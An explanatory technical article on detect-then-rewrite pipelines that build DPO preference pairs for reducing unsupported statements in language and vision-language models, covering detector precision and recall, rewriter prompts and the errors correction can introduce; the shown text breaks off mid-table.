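# Detect-then-rewrite pipelines for preference data, and the errors that rewriting introduces

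## What a detect-then-rewrite pipeline is and why it is used

A detect-then-rewrite pipeline produces training data that teaches a language model to keep to its source. The model first answers a question about a document or an image. A second model, the detector, flags the sentences that the source does not support, and a third, the rewriter, corrects them. Developers then train the original model on both versions, with the corrected answer labeled as the better one. Much of the published work concerns vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text, but the same steps apply to answers about documents.

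A small invented case shows the steps. A model receives this passage and a request to sum up the bridge's history:

The Marrow Lane footbridge opened in 1931. Engineers closed it in 2008 after inspectors found rust in the cables. It reopened to walkers and cyclists in 2011.

The model writes four sentences, and the pipeline handles them as follows.

| Original answer | Detector's finding | Rewritten answer |
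|---|---|---|
| The footbridge opened in 1931. | Supported | The footbridge opened in 1931. |
| It closed in 2008 because inspectors had found rust in the cables. | Supported | It closed in 2008 because inspectors had found rust in the cables. |
| The repairs cost the town £2 million. | Unsupported: the passage contains no cost | The closure lasted about three years. |
| Walkers and cyclists regained the bridge in 2011. | Supported | Walkers and cyclists regained the bridge in 2011. |

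An *unsupported sentence* contradicts the source or states something that a reader cannot infer from it. Many papers call such a sentence "hallucinated". The sentence about the £2 million may well be true, but it is flagged because nothing in the passage supports it. Its replacement does not appear in the passage either, but it counts as supported because a reader can infer it from the two dates.

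Some detectors work on units smaller than a sentence. A *claim* is a single factual statement extracted from a sentence so that a detector can check it separately. The sentence about the closure contains two claims: that the bridge closed in 2008, and that rust was the reason. If the model had got the year right but the reason wrong, checking each claim would show that only the reason needed correcting.

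Two figures describe how well a detector works. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real errors that it flags. Suppose a batch of answers contains 50 unsupported sentences, and a detector flags 40 sentences, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and its recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The other ten flags are *false alarms*, which are supported sentences that the detector flagged by mistake.

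A *preference pair* is two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the table, the rewrite is the *chosen response* and the original is the *rejected response*.

### How a model learns from a pair

The usual training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). In words, DPO adjusts the model so that the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. It measures the change against a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before training began. For any answer $y$, that change is the logarithm of a ratio between the two models' probabilities:

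$$\Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, compares the change for the chosen response with the change for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is the prompt, including the source passage or image.
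- $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
- $D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to the same answer.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
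- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference model.

The formula is derived from an older and more laborious method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model to score answers, then train the language model to earn high scores without drifting far from its starting point, the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that this second problem has an exact solution. Under a reward $r$, the best model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human choice, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another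 is $\sigma$ of the difference between the answers' rewards. The prompt term cancels in that difference, leaving an expression that contains only the two language models, so no separate reward model is necessary.

Before the first update, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss for each pair is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected response by 5, the difference is 10. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 1, and the loss falls to about 0.31. The loss would fall by the same amount if the log probability of the chosen response had fallen by 2 and that of the rejected response by 12, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes.

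The choice of $\beta$ matters. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tried values from 0.3 to 1.0 on one vision-language model. The share of unsupported sentences in the model's image descriptions was lowest at 0.6, where it was 51.4%. It was 57.2% at 0.3, where training was unstable, and 56.7% at 1.0, where the model stayed too close to the reference model to learn much.

The DPO loss suits pairs made by rewriting because it concentrates training on what the rewriter changed. A language model's log probability for an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the tokens before it. The two answers about the bridge begin with the same two sentences, so the terms for those sentences cancel. The answers first differ in the third sentence, and the fourth contributes to the difference only because it follows different text.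 However, the loss doesn't depend on whether the chosen response is correct. If the rewriter had written that the closure lasted five years, DPO would have pushed the model towards that sentence just as hard.

### Why developers build pairs this way

The obvious alternative is to sample two answers from the model and have someone pick the better one. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF-V* that long answers tend to have different merits and faults, so annotators often cannot agree on an overall ranking. Even a clear ranking does not supply the right answer. If both answers misread a clock in a photograph in different ways, for example, choosing between them does not reveal the time.

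In a human evaluation on 146 prompts, Yu and colleagues found errors in 61.0% of the answers from LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, and in 45.9% of those from GPT-4V, OpenAI's model with image input. If errors occurred independently, two LLaVA-1.5 answers to the same prompt would both contain one about 37% of the time. The real rate is probably higher, because models repeat their errors. In a separate analysis of familiar scenes, Yu and colleagues describe how several models tend to report a person whenever the picture shows a street, and a model that does this is likely to do it in both samples. A pair in which both answers contain the invented person gives DPO little signal to make that error less probable. Zhao and colleagues found that vision-language models almost always make errors when they describe an image in detail, so few of these descriptions could serve as an error-free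 chosen response.

A correction supplies the better answer, so the model doesn't have to produce one. It also leaves most of the wording alone, so the two answers in the pair differ in little besides the error. Yu and colleagues reported that 200 pairs with human corrections reduced errors about as much as a set of rankings ten times the size. The rankings came from another project with different prompts and answers, so the difference in the amount of data needed may be only partly due to the format.

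Preference pairs can also be made the opposite way, by planting errors in a good answer. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that planted errors are not the model's own, so training against them does little about the mistakes it actually makes. They describe finding and revising the model's own errors as the most widely adopted approach. Its main drawback, they say, is that the revised text may be something the model would almost never have written.

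People can find and correct the errors by hand, as they did for *RLHF-V*. The answers in that data set averaged 64 words and needed 2.65 corrected segments each, so correcting them at scale is slow. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang et al., 2024) compared the cost of three ways to produce 16,000 preference pairs.

| Source of the corrections | Cost for 16,000 pairs | Time per pair | Training time beforehand |
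|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | $4,800 | 20 seconds or more | None |
| GPT-4V | $1,600 | 8 seconds | None |
| Detect-then-rewrite pipeline | $600 | 5 seconds | 5.7 hours |

That works out at 30 cents a pair for people, 10 cents for GPT-4V and just under 4 cents for the pipeline. At 5 seconds a pair, the pipeline takes about 22 hours to produce 16,000 pairs. Training brings the total to 28 hours, compared with about 36 for GPT-4V, so it saves less time than you would expect from the seconds per pair. Twenty seconds looks like a low minimum for a human annotator, who has to compare a paragraph with an image and correct two or three mistakes. All the prices date from 2024, and they don't measure the quality of the resulting pairs.

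Xiao and colleagues give a second reason for using the pipeline, besides money. They connect it with *scalable oversight*, the effort to have machines help people supervise AI systems whose output people could not check thoroughly on their own. Some methods in that field have one model criticise another's output, and others break a hard judgement into easier ones. The pipeline does both. Deciding whether one sentence fits an image, or repairing a sentence once its error has been identified, is easier than producing a faultless answer from scratch. This division of the task allowed the use of fairly modest open models, with a fine-tuned version of InternVL as detector and LLaVA-1.5 as rewriter. It also seems to have mattered for the results, because most of the benefit of training disappeared when the rewriter worked without the detector's findings.

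The comparison with scalable oversight fits the pipeline's division of labour better than its independence from people. Xiao and colleagues stress that their pipeline needs no ground-truth data to run. However, they trained its detector on sentence labels from GPT-4 and GPT-4V, and GPT-4 relied on human annotations of the pictures to label image descriptions. The detector therefore still depends indirectly on human judgement, and it can reproduce GPT-4's errors.

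### Origins

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a model criticise its own harmful answers according to written principles and then revise them. They trained a model to imitate the revisions, but their preference data compared two sampled answers instead of using the revisions as chosen responses. In November 2023, Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to factual errors with HA-DPO, in which GPT-4 compared image descriptions with human annotations of the images, corrected the errors, and supplied both responses in each preference pair. In December 2023, *RLHF-V* used human annotators to correct the faulty segments in answers to 1,400 prompts. In early 2024, Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* used revisions as chosen responses and the answers they replaced as rejected ones. The name "detect-then-rewrite" comes from Xiao and colleagues, who in April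 2024 replaced both the annotators and GPT-4 at the correction stage with open models, and added a form of DPO that weights errors by severity. Their paper appeared at AAAI in 2025.

Text-only systems adopted the same sequence. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes RAG-HAT, a system for answers based on retrieved documents. A trained detector writes descriptions of the errors, and GPT-4 uses them to revise the answer. Pairing an accurate answer with an inaccurate one is still current practice, and *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) starts from it. There is now more disagreement about who should write the accurate answer. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) argues that text from an outside model is a poor match for the trained model's usual output, so it has the trained model correct its own answers after a verification step. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data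 for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) uses no rewriter. The model generates several answers, and a trained classifier selects which to use as the chosen and rejected answers.

### Where errors can enter

When a rewriter does supply the chosen response, errors can arise at three stages. First, the detector might miss the invented £2 million, or wrongly flag the reopening in 2011 and send a correct sentence to be rewritten. Second, the rewriter may miscount the years of closure or drop the cyclists while tidying up. An error that the rewrite introduces is a *correction harm*, whether or not a false alarm prompted it. Third, in pipelines that check the rewrite, the check can let a faulty correction into the training data or discard a good one.

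## How the detector flags unsupported sentences

A detector that locates an error more precisely leaves less for the rewriter to work out. Suppose the model had written that the Marrow Lane footbridge closed in 2009 because inspectors found rust in the cables. The passage gives the year as 2008, and the rest of the sentence is correct. A detector could report this error in four ways, depending on the unit of text it flags.

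| Unit | What the detector reports | What the rewriter still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | The answer contains an error | The sentence, the faulty part and the correct year |
| Sentence | The second sentence is unsupported | The faulty part and the correct year |
| Claim | "The bridge closed in 2009" is unsupported | The words that express the claim, and the correct year |
| Word span | "2009" is unsupported | The correct year |

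A flag on the whole answer is enough to discard it or ask the model for another, but it gives a rewriter little to go on. Xiao and colleagues put the rewriter in a similar position by leaving out the detector's findings. LLaVA-1.5 mentioned objects that were not in the picture in 46.3% of its descriptions before training, 42.1% after training on the pairs made without those findings, and 5.3% after training on pairs from the full pipeline.

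A sentence often contains several claims, so a flag on the sentence only narrows down where the error is. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski et al., 2025) compared sentence-level and fact-level flags by asking GPT-4o to correct biographies that GPT-3 had written, with no source to consult. When GPT-4o received only the biography, 23% of the sentences in its corrected version were factual. A list of the wrong sentences raised the share to 25%, and a list of the wrong facts raised it to 31%. These are relative gains of 10.6% and 35.5%, calculated before rounding.

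This experiment tested correcting finished text, not building training data, and GPT-4o had to rely on its memory. A rewriter with access to the source can check a whole flagged sentence, so claims probably help it less. The two lists also came from different detectors, so differences in accuracy may explain some of the gap. Using claims also requires a model to extract them from the text first, and Sawczyn and colleagues found that extraction can fail on short, uninformative sentences.

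Word spans are the most exact unit to flag. In RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on documents, human annotators marked the unsupported words. According to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), half of the marked spans are five tokens or shorter, and only 9.2% are longer than 20. Flagging the whole sentence therefore usually sends the rewriter a good deal of supported text along with the error.

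However, a span shows where an error is but not what is wrong. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) reproduces a RAGTruth answer about quartiles, the three values that divide data into four equal parts. According to the source, the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. The answer has "highest 75%", and the annotators marked both words. A rewriter could change the phrase to "lowest 75%" or "highest 25%".

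The next two detectors also flag sentences, but they add a written reason to each flag. A reason such as "the passage gives 2008, not 2009" gives the rewriter almost all the information that a flagged span or claim would, if the reason is correct.

### A detector for answers about images

Xiao and colleagues first asked the vision-language model they wanted to improve for detailed descriptions of images and for answers to questions that require reasoning about a picture. GPT-4V labeled the reasoning answers using the images. GPT-4 labeled the descriptions using the human annotations of the objects in each picture and their attributes and positions.

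The label for each unsupported sentence had four parts:

- **Type:** an object that is not there, a wrong attribute such as a color, or a wrong relationship between objects.
- **Reason:** an explanation of why the sentence does not fit the image.
- **Severity:** 1 for a minor detail, 2 for a noticeable error that leaves the scene understandable, and 3 for an error that fundamentally changes the viewer's understanding of it.
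- **Reason for the severity score.**

For example, if a description of an empty street mentioned a dog by a doorway, the label might contain the type "object", an explanation that the picture has no dog, and a severity of 3, with the reason that an invented animal changes the scene. Supported sentences received a severity of 0 and no reasons.

Xiao and colleagues then trained InternVL to write such a label for any sentence, given the image and the prompt. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The ratio of unsupported to supported training sentences mattered a good deal. After trying several, they settled on 1 to 1.2, so about 45% of the training sentences were unsupported.

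The detector correctly classified 85.6% of claims and 86.9% of longer segments in the image-to-text part of MHaluBench, a public benchmark. The strongest alternative, UNIHD, uses GPT-4V to extract claims and then check them with visual tools. It correctly classified 81.9% of claims and 84.6% of segments.

Xiao and colleagues hand-labeled a second test set, MFHaluBench, which records the type of each error. They compared their detector with two general models, each given two worked examples in the prompt.

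| Detector | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Correct error type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained InternVL | 87.8% | 88.8% | 87.3% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4V | 59.7% | 98.7% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 55.5% | 100% | 56.7% | 36.7% |

The near-perfect recall of the two general models is less impressive because they also seem to flag most supported segments. All three rows of scores fit a test set in which about 54% of the segments contain an error. With that share, LLaVA must have flagged about 94% of the supported segments, GPT-4V about 78%, and the trained detector about 14%. GPT-4V supplied some of the training labels, so it is encouraging that the trained detector flagged far fewer supported segments than GPT-4V did.

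The last column of the table shows that the detector gets the type of error right only about three times in four, so the rewriter probably receives a misleading reason with some correct flags.

### A detector for answers about documents

*RAG-HAT* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started with human labels from RAGTruth, a data set of 17,790 answers to 2,965 tasks, including answering questions, describing businesses from structured data, and summarizing news. Annotators found unsupported text in 43.1% of the answers, but the data set lacked detailed explanations that a rewriter could use.

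To produce them, Song and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the source, the full answer and one sentence from that answer. They asked it to explain whether the source supported the sentence, add what they call "defensive advice" about borderline wording, and finish with a label. If its label differed from the human one, they had it try again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

One answer called an avocado ale popular among customers, but the source contained only one customer's recommendation. The defensive advice was that a strict reader might object to "popular". Such advice lets the pipeline tighten a doubtful sentence even when the detector does not flag it.

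The repeated attempts check only the final label, so GPT-4 Turbo could reach the right label for a wrong reason and its explanation would still enter the detector's training data.

Song and colleagues trained the detector in two stages, each starting from Llama-3-8B, an open language model. In the first stage, a model learned to output only the label. In the second, another model learned to write the explanation and the defensive advice, with the label as part of its input. In use, the second model explains the first model's label but cannot change it. If the first model wrongly flags a correct sentence, the rewriter may therefore receive a plausible argument for changing it.

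The reported metrics are precision, recall and F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is high only if both are high.

| Test on RAGTruth | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | 87.3% | 80.8% | 83.9% |
| Sentences, all tasks | 76.0% | 71.3% | 73.6% |
| Sentences, question answering | 69.8% | 63.5% | 66.5% |
| Sentences, structured data | 79.1% | 80.4% | 79.7% |
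| Sentences, news summaries | 71.2% | 49.2% | 58.2% |

The answer-level scores are higher partly because the task is easier. If an answer contains three unsupported sentences, finding one is enough to classify the answer correctly. A rewriter needs all three, so only the sentence-level scores matter for this pipeline. They vary widely between tasks, and in news summaries the detector misses about half of the unsupported sentences.

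#### Why the label and explanation are separate

Song and colleagues also trained a single model to write the explanation and the label together. Its sentence-level F1 was 65.8%, nearly eight points below the label-only model's. They suspect that the explanation outweighed the label in the training loss. The loss covers every token the model has to produce, so if an explanation takes 99 tokens and the label takes one, the label contributes about 1% of the terms. A further round of DPO, with pairs based on whether the label was correct, raised F1 to 68.4%.

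The output order may also have contributed. The prompt that produced the training data puts the explanation before the label, so a mistake in the explanation can carry over to the label.

More recent work suggests that the difficulty comes from training a model to imitate explanations, not from having it reason before it answers. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reason about an answer and then list the answer's unsupported spans, rewarding it for the list's accuracy. The model reached an F1 of 63.3% on RAGTruth's spans, compared with 50.1% for a model trained to copy a larger model's reasoning.

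### How precision depends on the number of errors

Based on RAG-HAT's sentence-level scores, in a batch with 1,000 unsupported sentences, the detector would flag 713 of them and miss 287. It would also flag about 225 supported sentences, so about 24% of its flags would be wrong.

These counts hold only for text with about as many errors as the test set. Precision falls as errors become rarer, even if the detector itself does not change. Let $p$ be the share of sentences that are unsupported, $r$ the detector's recall, and $f$ the share of supported sentences that it wrongly flags. Then:

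$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The first term in the denominator counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. As $p$ falls, there are fewer errors to find and more supported sentences to flag by mistake.

To apply the formula to RAG-HAT, we need an estimate of $f$. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) counts 1,269 unsupported statements among 16,371 drawn from RAGTruth, or 7.8%. If the share in RAG-HAT's sentence-level test was the same, its detector wrongly flagged about 1.9% of supported sentences. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 sentences if $r$ and $f$ stayed constant.

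| Unsupported sentences | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,070 | 161 | 87% |
| 7.8% | 553 | 175 | 76% |
| 4% | 285 | 182 | 61% |
| 2% | 143 | 185 | 43% |
| 1% | 71 | 187 | 28% |

The number of false alarms barely changes, but the number of correct flags collapses. At 2%, more than half of the flags are wrong.

A 2% share of unsupported sentences is realistic for current models. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading American developers had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarizing documents. In RAGTruth, which contains answers from much older models, the rate for news summaries is around 30%. If one in ten five-sentence summaries contains a single unsupported sentence, 2% of all sentences are unsupported. A developer who reruns the pipeline on a model that it has already improved would face the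 same problem.

The image detector loses more precision when errors are rare. It wrongly flags about 14% of supported segments on MFHaluBench, but its precision there is still 87.8% because errors are so common. If only 10% of segments contained an error, its precision would be about 41%. The error rate in the long image descriptions that Xiao and colleagues collected from LLaVA-1.5 was probably well above 10%, so a smaller share of the flags in their data would have been wrong.

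These figures are projections, but Hobbs and Hinson report measured results. Their company sells GauntletScore, which combines the judgments of three commercial models. It caught 90.8% of the unsupported RAGTruth statements and wrongly flagged 15.1% of the supported ones. That is about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 false alarms, for a precision of 34%. One of the three models, working alone, caught only 78.9% of the unsupported statements but wrongly flagged 7.3% of the supported ones, for a precision of 48%.

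Even so, GauntletScore has the higher *balanced accuracy*, 87.8% to 85.8%. This measure averages the share of supported statements that a detector accepts and the share of unsupported ones that it catches, weighting both equally however rare errors are. A developer who picks a detector by balanced accuracy could therefore get more false alarms for each real error caught.

In practice $r$ and $f$ do not stay constant either, partly because they depend on how common errors were in the detector's training data. Huang and Lane (2026) found in *SHAM-Bench* that a detector trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the training examples contain errors, flagged far too much when errors were rare. A detector trained on RAGTruth's summaries, where errors are sparse, missed many errors in other collections. The ratio that Xiao and colleagues chose worked well on their tests, but it might not suit a model that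 makes few mistakes.

Developers can trade recall for precision by acting only on flags that pass a higher confidence threshold or that a second detector confirms. This is often sensible for training data, because the pipeline can leave out answers with no flags. Missed errors are harder to deal with in answers that the pipeline keeps.

### How accurate detectors are now

*Mycelium* (2026) argues that scores for answers, claims and spans measure different tasks. A higher score on one unit therefore does not show that a detector is better than one tested on another. Span scores are the strictest, because researchers usually calculate them from individual characters. If the annotators marked "highest 75%" in the answer about quartiles and a detector marks only "highest", it has found 7 of the 11 characters. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 64% and its F1 is 78%, even though a rewriter would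 easily find the error.

LettuceDetect, a small detector from early 2025, marks unsupported spans in an answer. It takes the source, question and answer as a single input and estimates the probability that each token of the answer is unsupported. It then groups neighboring tokens with a probability above 0.5 into spans. Kovács and Recski report that it checks 30 to 60 answers a second on one GPU, so it could screen 16,000 answers in under ten minutes. It doesn't explain why a span is unsupported, so a rewriter would have to work that out from the source.

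Dong and colleagues took a slower approach with SOPO. When their detector made a poor attempt during training, a larger model could point out flaws in its reasoning and ask a guiding question, without giving away the answer. After training, the detector works without the larger model. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a third system, a successor to LettuceDetect that also covers program code and the output of software tools.

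The next table compares results on RAGTruth. GPT-5 and o3 are OpenAI models from 2025 that received a prompt but no special training for the task.

| Detector | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-HAT (2024) | – | – | – | 83.9% |
| LettuceDetect, large (2025) | 64.9% | 54.0% | 58.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5 | 30.7% | 71.1% | 42.9% | – |
| o3 | 43.8% | 63.2% | 51.8% | – |
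| LettuceDetect successor, 2B (2026) | – | – | – | 81.8% |
| SOPO, 4B (2026) | 67.3% | 59.8% | 63.3% | 84.8% |

The best answer-level score has risen by less than a point since RAG-HAT. Span-level scores have improved faster, but SOPO still misses about 40% of the unsupported text, and about a third of the text it marks is supported. GPT-5 finds more of the unsupported text than any other detector in the table, but it marks more than two supported characters for every unsupported one.

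The specialized detectors also lose much of their advantage outside the data they were trained on. Huang and Lane ran seven detection methods on 6,461 answers from six kinds of task. GPT-5-mini, prompted and with reasoning enabled, did best at sentence level, with an average F1 of 0.69. LettuceDetect and a model fine-tuned on RAGTruth both scored 0.64, and MiniCheck, a widely used 2024 detector trained on synthetic examples, scored 0.63. LettuceDetect reached 0.84 on RAGTruth's question answering, which resembles its training data, but only 0.34 on biographies. Huang and Lane average the F1 scores of individual answers instead of pooling all the text, so their figures are not comparable with those in the table above.

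*RAGognizer* (2026) found the same pattern when it measured how reliably detectors rank answers with errors above answers without them, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. LettuceDetect scored 92 on RAGTruth's question answering and between 61 and 77 on three other collections. MiniCheck, which was not trained on RAGTruth, scored 63 there and between 72 and 83 on the others.

The gap is widest for program code. Kovács and colleagues planted errors in coding answers and found that the older LettuceDetect reached a span F1 of only 0.17 on them, while prompted general-purpose large models reached 0.22 at most. Their new detector, trained on similar examples, reached 0.60. A developer who wants to run the pipeline on a new kind of source should probably expect to label new data for it, or at least to test the detector on that source first.

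Detectors that check single statements are usually compared on LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven sets of human-labeled statements and documents. In mid-November 2026, the best published result was a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, by a model from Bespoke Labs. Hobbs and Hinson report an almost identical score for GauntletScore, which on average wrongly flags 18 of every 100 supported statements and misses 23 of every 100 unsupported ones. They also tested a general-purpose frontier model on a sample of 2,992 statements, asking it a single question about each. It scored 79.6%, and GauntletScore's 80.0% on the same sample was not significantly better. Specialized detectors no longer have a clear lead in accuracy on this test, though they may still be worth using for their speed and cost.

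Finding exactly where the errors are in answers about images also remains difficult. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes one set of competition results in which the leading team scored 0.49 for overlap with the human annotations. This score is the amount of text that both the detector and the annotators marked, divided by the amount that either marked.

Some of the remaining errors are in the human labels. A review by Seo and colleagues, which *FaithLens* (2025) cites, found that 9.1% of the examples in LLM-AggreFact and a second benchmark were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. In Huang and Lane's benchmark, GPT-5-mini completely missed about a quarter of the spans that annotators had marked. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort these misses by cause, and it attributed 64% of them to questionable annotations. If that is right, about 16% of the marked spans are doubtful. No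 person checked GPT-5.4's verdicts, and a language model may well favor another model's judgment over an annotator's. Still, a detector trained on wrong labels can learn to repeat the annotators' mistakes, and a benchmark that contains them will count some of the detector's correct decisions as errors.

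## How the rewriter turns flags into a corrected answer

A rewriter is a language model prompted with the original answer, the detector's findings and, in most systems, the question and its source. Each finding identifies an unsupported sentence, usually with a reason. The rewriter has to return a complete answer instead of a list of corrections, because DPO compares two complete responses to the same prompt.

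The prompt that Xiao and colleagues used to collect GPT-4's labels for their detector includes an example of a good correction. The original description has a woman in a white shirt on a tennis court, with a racket in her right hand and green chairs around her. According to the findings, she is in a stadium, she is wearing a tank top, the racket is in her left hand and the chairs are blue. The corrected description changes those four details and keeps almost every other word.

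The example also shows why a rewriter needs the whole answer. The tennis court appears again three sentences later, in a description of the rows of chairs, and no finding covers that mention. The corrected version changes this second "tennis court" to "stadium" too, but the same sentence still ends with chairs at various distances "from the court". A rewriter that received only the flagged sentences could not have fixed either reference.

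*Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao et al., 2024) describes a system that corrects finished summaries rather than building preference data. Its detector checks one sentence at a time, and a second model writes feedback on each flagged sentence. The rewriter then receives all the feedback at once, so it can fit each edit to the surrounding text.

### Two rewriters that produce training data

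Xiao and colleagues rewrote the answers using LLaVA, which they did not train for the task, and a zero-shot prompt, which gives instructions but no worked examples. In their pilot tests, LLaVA followed instructions and rewrote text well, and it cost less than a commercial model. One version of their paper says they used LLaVA-1.6-34B, and another says LLaVA-1.5-13B, which they also went on to train.

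The rewriter receives the original answer and the detector's findings, which include the type, reason and severity score for each error. The type indicates what kind of edit to make. For example, an object that is not in the picture must be removed, while a wrong color must be replaced with the right one. The paper's description of this step does not list the image as an input, although LLaVA can read images. If LLaVA worked without the image, its only information about the picture came from the answer and the findings.

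Song and colleagues' RAG-HAT, a pipeline for answers about documents, uses GPT-4 Turbo as its rewriter, a much stronger model than LLaVA, and always gives it the source. It uses one prompt for answers with a flagged sentence and another for answers with none.

#### The prompt for flagged answers

The first prompt gives GPT-4 Turbo the original request with its source text, the full answer and a report of the errors, along with instructions to correct those errors with as few changes as possible. Small changes protect the supported sentences and focus DPO on the errors.

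GPT-4 Turbo may reword other parts of the answer to keep it coherent. For example, if it removes the sentence that introduces a restaurant, it may have to replace a later "it" with the restaurant's name. However, the prompt contains no instruction to look for errors missing from the report, so an error that the detector overlooked will often stay in the answer.

GPT-4 Turbo is prompted to repeat the answer as it stands if no change is necessary. It can therefore overrule a false alarm, and it has some basis for doing so because its input includes the source. If it repeats the answer, the chosen and rejected responses would be identical, so the DPO loss for that pair would stay constant and the pair would neither help nor harm training.

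The prompt also requires GPT-4 Turbo to write a short plan of its changes before the revised answer, so it has to decide what to edit before it starts rewriting. Only the revised answer belongs in the preference pair.

#### The prompt for sound answers

For an answer with no flagged sentences, the second prompt passes on the detector's defensive advice about borderline wording.

Song and colleagues produced the training examples for this advice by having GPT-4 Turbo argue against its own verdict. When it was confident a sentence was sound, it had to name the part others might mistake for an error and explain how it would answer them. When it believed a sentence was unsupported, it had to say which part it would challenge if others thought the sentence was accurate. The advice on a sound sentence can therefore contain both an objection and a defense, and the rewriter has to decide whether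 to act on the objection.

The prompt restricts the rewriter more tightly than the first one does:

- It may edit existing sentences but may not add new ones.
- It may not add new information.
- It should change only the sentences that it thinks need changing, and can ignore the other concerns.
- It must list the sentences that it intends to change, and the list may be empty.

The first prompt does not ban new information, because correcting a wrong year, for example, means adding a fact that the original answer lacked. A sound answer needs no such fact, and anything the rewriter adds to it could be a new error. Song and colleagues say they confine the edits to particular sentences because of this risk. Letting the rewriter ignore concerns also matters, because the detector gives advice about sentences that it considers correct. If the rewriter had to act on every objection, it would weaken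 many statements that the source supports.

In the earlier avocado ale example, "popular among customers" could become "recommended by a customer". The source fully supports the new wording, and the answer loses very little. But the detector accepted the response that this pair marks as rejected, and many readers would accept it too. Training on the pair teaches the model a stricter standard than the detector applies.

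The measured benefit of the advice is small. Song and colleagues trained one model on the full data and another on data made without defensive advice, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare their answers to questions from WebGLM, a question-answering data set. The model trained on the full data won 51.5% of the comparisons. They describe the WebGLM test set as 1,000 questions, and with that many, a result within about three percentage points of 50% could easily be chance. The comparison also measured general answer quality, so it doesn't show whether the advice reduced unsupported statements.

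### How much the findings help

The earlier experiment without the detector's findings gives an idea of how much a rewriter depends on them. Xiao and colleagues' full pipeline reduced the share of image descriptions with invented objects to 5.3%, but without the findings, the share fell only to 42.1%.

The full version also used the detector's severity scores to weight the training, which a pipeline without a detector can't do. But the weighting explains little of the gap, since ordinary DPO with the findings and no weighting reduced the share to 6.7%. On AMBER, a second benchmark for image descriptions, 36.4% of responses contained invented objects before training, 32.4% after training on pairs made without findings, and 13.4% with the full method.

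These figures measure the trained model, not the rewrites. The most likely explanation for them is that LLaVA could not find the errors without help. In the detection test described earlier, LLaVA-1.6-34B flagged nearly every segment, whether or not it contained an error. A rewriter that can barely tell correct segments from incorrect ones will leave many errors in place and change some correct details. The chosen responses would then be hardly more accurate than the rejected ones, and the model would have little to learn from the difference during DPO.

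The ablation removes the flags and the reasons together, so it cannot show which matters more. Wadhwa and colleagues separated the two in their work on summaries. Their full system uses MiniCheck to flag sentences. For each flagged sentence, the feedback model generates a quote of the faulty words, an explanation of the error and a suggested fix. The rewriter receives this feedback and the source document, with instructions to edit as little as possible.

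The table compares the full system with three simpler ones on 267 short summaries, about 57% of which were already free of errors. It shows the share of summaries that scored better after rewriting. The Llama 3 models had extra training on feedback and corrections written by GPT-4, while GPT-4 worked only from prompts.

| What the rewriter worked from | Llama 3 (8B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A general instruction to improve factual consistency | 11% | 13% |
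| The same instruction, but only for summaries that the detector flagged | 9% | 19% |
| Written feedback, with no separate detector | 1% | 25% |
| Written feedback on the sentences that the detector flagged | 17% | 21% |

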